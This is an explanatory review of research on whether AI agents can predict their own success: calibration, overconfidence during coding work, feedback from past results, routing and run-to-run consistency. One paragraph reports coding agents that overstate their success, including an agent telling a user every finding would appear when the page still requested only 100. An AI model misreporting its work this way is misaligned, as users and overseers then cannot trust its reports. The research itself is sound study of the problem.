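Suppose an agent earns $1 for each task it gets right and loses $3 for each one it gets wrong, because someone has to repair the damage. If its chance of success is p, it earns an average of p − 3(1 − p) dollars per attempt, so attempting a task is profitable on average only when p is above 75%. The agent faces 50 easy tasks, on which it succeeds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which it succeeds 30% of the time. It attempts a task only if it thinks its chance of success is above 75%.

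| Agent | Estimate on easy tasks | Estimate on hard tasks | Tasks attempted | Expected profit | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 95% | 85% | All | −$60 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Knows only its average | 60% | 60% | None | $0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident, minus 15 points | 80% | 70% | Easy | $30 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Well informed | 90% | 30% | Easy | $30 | 0 | 0.81 |

AUROC is a common measure of how well estimates separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

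The agent that knows only its average success rate is perfectly calibrated but earns nothing. Subtracting 15 percentage points from every estimate turns the overconfident agent's loss into a profit, although the agent has learned nothing new about any task. Lowering every estimate can therefore help, but only if the agent already gives easy tasks higher estimates than hard ones. All four agents would complete 60% of the tasks if they attempted everything, so the differences in profit come entirely from their predictions of their own success.

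### Learning from failed contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before writing any code. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

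A second experiment tested whether a model learns about its own abilities from failure. The model received nine job offers in a row, each for one Python task. For each, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. An accepted job earned $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it did not, and the model saw the result before the next offer. Its earlier jobs and results stayed in its context.

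The researchers drew the jobs from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They ran 512 sequences, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable jobs. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per offer.

Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and earned much more by the ninth offer. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model's average estimate remained above 50%, even though their instructions included a warning that an earlier failure was a sign of overconfidence.

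The profits came mainly from accepting fewer jobs. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half the jobs, the ideal share, but its AUROC did not improve. Its estimates of its chance of success fell only a little, but it was risk-averse, so it refused many more jobs. AUROC rose slightly for most models and fell for several smaller ones.

This is real learning, but it is limited. Every model had failed the unsolvable jobs, so a model could predict well by recognising tasks that are hard for all models, even if it couldn't identify its own particular weaknesses. The researchers also had to switch off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it could. They did not run the sequences with the results removed, so some of the extra caution may have come from the repeated warnings.

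### Does confidence change as the work goes on?

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repair tasks, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every call. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose even on tasks they failed, though more slowly than on tasks they solved. Only four of the ten models ranked their tasks by likelihood of success significantly better after finishing than at the first step, and reasoning models had no advantage.

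In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 harder repairs. A separate agent running on the same model made each estimate. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work it saw the record of the attempt, and afterwards it saw the finished code. In a final version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

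| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Three-quarters through | Finished work | Finished work, after a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

GPT's estimates of success were slightly higher after it reviewed the finished work than beforehand, while the other two models' estimates were lower. But all three models gave higher estimates for the finished code than for the attempt three-quarters of the way through. When the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimating agent initially gave a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of an internal option. It raised this to 82% because the finished code looked sensible, but the code failed.

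Every model's AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it (0.58 against 0.62 for GPT), but none of the differences was significant.

As models worked on a task, their growing doubt mostly failed to predict whether they would fail. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of 17% was below its actual success rate, and its estimates distinguished successes from failures barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52). Its confidence had fallen more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). An agent that used these estimates to decide when to give up would have been about as likely to abandon an attempt that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

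### Does looking for bugs help?

The bug hunt reduced overconfidence in all three models but cost about twice as much as an ordinary review. In one repair, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of working, but the change failed. It was meant to add a field to a search, and the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results.

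Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the bug hunt helped models recognize bad code or just made them more pessimistic. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on code that worked and 12 on code that did not, so the bug hunt did not help it tell the two apart. A recalibration formula lowered ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the bug hunt. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working code and 18 on failing code, and Claude's by 8 and 16. This suggests that both models found real faults, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

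Even after the bug hunt, the agents' estimates were less accurate than if each agent had ignored the task and always stated its model's average success rate. The estimates had Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Always stating the average would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

Agents make similar errors when they report their work to users. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69% of the unfaithful claims it found as overstated success. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every finding, but the page still requested only 100. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward work for looking complete without reliably checking that it is.

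*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search tends to make agents overconfident, while running code gives them firmer feedback. This is a problem for forecasting agents, which depend heavily on search. Even with feedback, agents can misjudge their own answers. In *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026), agents that had seen the results of their actions still had underconfidence rates above 44% on multi-turn tasks.

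### What does a record of past results teach?

In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave four models a longer record than Barkan and colleagues did, but of quiz questions instead of agents' tasks. Each model answered 50 questions, stating its confidence and receiving a score each time. The researchers showed the model this record, with a running verdict such as "overconfident", before each new question.

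| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With the record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| "Think step by step" | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The record improved ECE in both comparisons but slightly lowered AUROC when the model also reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped calibration much more, but mostly because it improved the answers. Accuracy rose by 14.3 points and ECE fell by 0.145, as would be expected if confidence stayed just as high while more answers were right. An agent's calibration can therefore improve just because it gets better at the task.

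Ten rounds of feedback worked about as well as 50 or 100, much as people in calibration training gained most from their first report. Fang and colleagues also tried a scoring rule that rewards overconfidence, though they call it strictly proper, and the results barely changed. The models probably responded to being told they were overconfident rather than to the details of their scores.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models to predict their accuracy on 11 kinds of visual task, such as counting objects and reading charts. They assessed predictions of overall accuracy separately from predictions of which tasks would be hard. Open models predicted 84% on average and scored 72%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18 and 12 points higher than they predicted. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% overall and scored 87%, but it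 predicted its lowest accuracy on finding details in large images, where it scored 94%.

When Kim and Moon showed models up to 15 of their past answers, marked right or wrong, the models mostly repeated the share they had got right. Models trained on their past accuracy learned how accurate they were overall, even on unfamiliar kinds of task. But they identified the harder of two unfamiliar kinds in only 48 to 68% of pairs, while using other models' average accuracy identified it in 94 to 96%. A developer who wants to know where an agent will fail may learn more from other models' results than from asking the agent.

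Two other papers support this. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) finds that a model's estimates of difficulty predict another model's performance about as well as its own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) finds that a model has no inherent advantage in predicting whether its own answers are correct, though a record of past results helps.

Models may still contain better information about their weaknesses than their stated predictions reflect. Kim and Moon also looked at the probabilities a model assigned to the words of its answers, which software can sometimes read directly. After five unmarked questions of each kind, these probabilities tracked the model's weaknesses better than its stated predictions did.

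### Acting on a self-prediction

An accurate self-assessment is useful only if the agent acts on it. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models on tasks with two parts that required different skills. It mainly measured how often a model went ahead with a part in one of its weak subjects and got it wrong. Showing models their own calibration scores did not significantly reduce this rate, but it fell from 60% to 14% when software used the scores to route parts in weak subjects elsewhere.

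The measure favours the routing rule because it doesn't count the correct answers that models would have given if allowed to try. A rule that blocked every attempt would get a perfect score. Even so, the result is a good reason to have the software decide when an agent asks for help, instead of relying on a written lesson. The software should first recalibrate the agent's estimates, because *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking but too high to use as a probability.

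### Training agents on their own outcomes

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its chance of success at each step of ALFWorld, a household game. The reward depended on how close each estimate was to the eventual result. Four versions of the training improved the model's calibration, lowering its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but its success rate stayed at about 20%.

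Hathidara points out that much of the fall in ECE came from learning the base rate. Failed games ran longer, so only about 6% of all steps belonged to games the agent won. But AUROC over the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, so the agent had also become better at distinguishing games it would win from games it would lose. Among the tenth of early steps where it was most confident, 56 to 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training.

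The agent learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. In a second text game, it got somewhat better at distinguishing failing attempts from successful ones early on, and its success rate rose from 15% to 26%.

Training may also fail to teach models to detect the errors they make confidently, which are the most dangerous. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) suggest this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, where they trained ten models to predict their accuracy on factual questions.

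### Do agents become more consistent?

An agent's failures are hard to predict if its results vary from run to run. When it solves a task on half of its attempts, the best possible forecast is 50%, and nobody can say beforehand which attempts will work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this variation by running 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. If p is the share of runs that succeed, then

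Consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The score measures consistency separately from ability, so an agent that always fails still scores 1.

Consistency was low for every model, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. AUROC generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on a broader test of research and tool use, where some of the newest models did worse. These comparisons are between generations of models, so they don't show that any agent learned from experience.

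Learning from experience can make an agent's results less consistent. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of lesson memory by running agents through the same sets of web tasks three times. The spread between runs was larger with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with it. Three runs give only a rough measure of spread, but a plausible reason for the increase is that early luck affects which lessons an agent stores.

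The effect of ReasoningBank also depended on the order of the tasks. The agent's average success rate rose by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, which starts with easier ones, but fell by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled them. A developer who tests a lesson memory only once, in one order, could easily credit the memory for a gain that came from luck.

Few studies follow an agent's calibration through a long series of tasks with feedback. Barkan and colleagues stopped after nine jobs, and Ye and colleagues followed hundreds of tasks but measured success, not confidence. A developer could combine the two designs by asking for a probability before every task and running copies of the agent with and without feedback, with the tasks in several orders. They would need to plot average confidence, AUROC and success rate separately, because a fall in confidence alone could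 just be pessimism.
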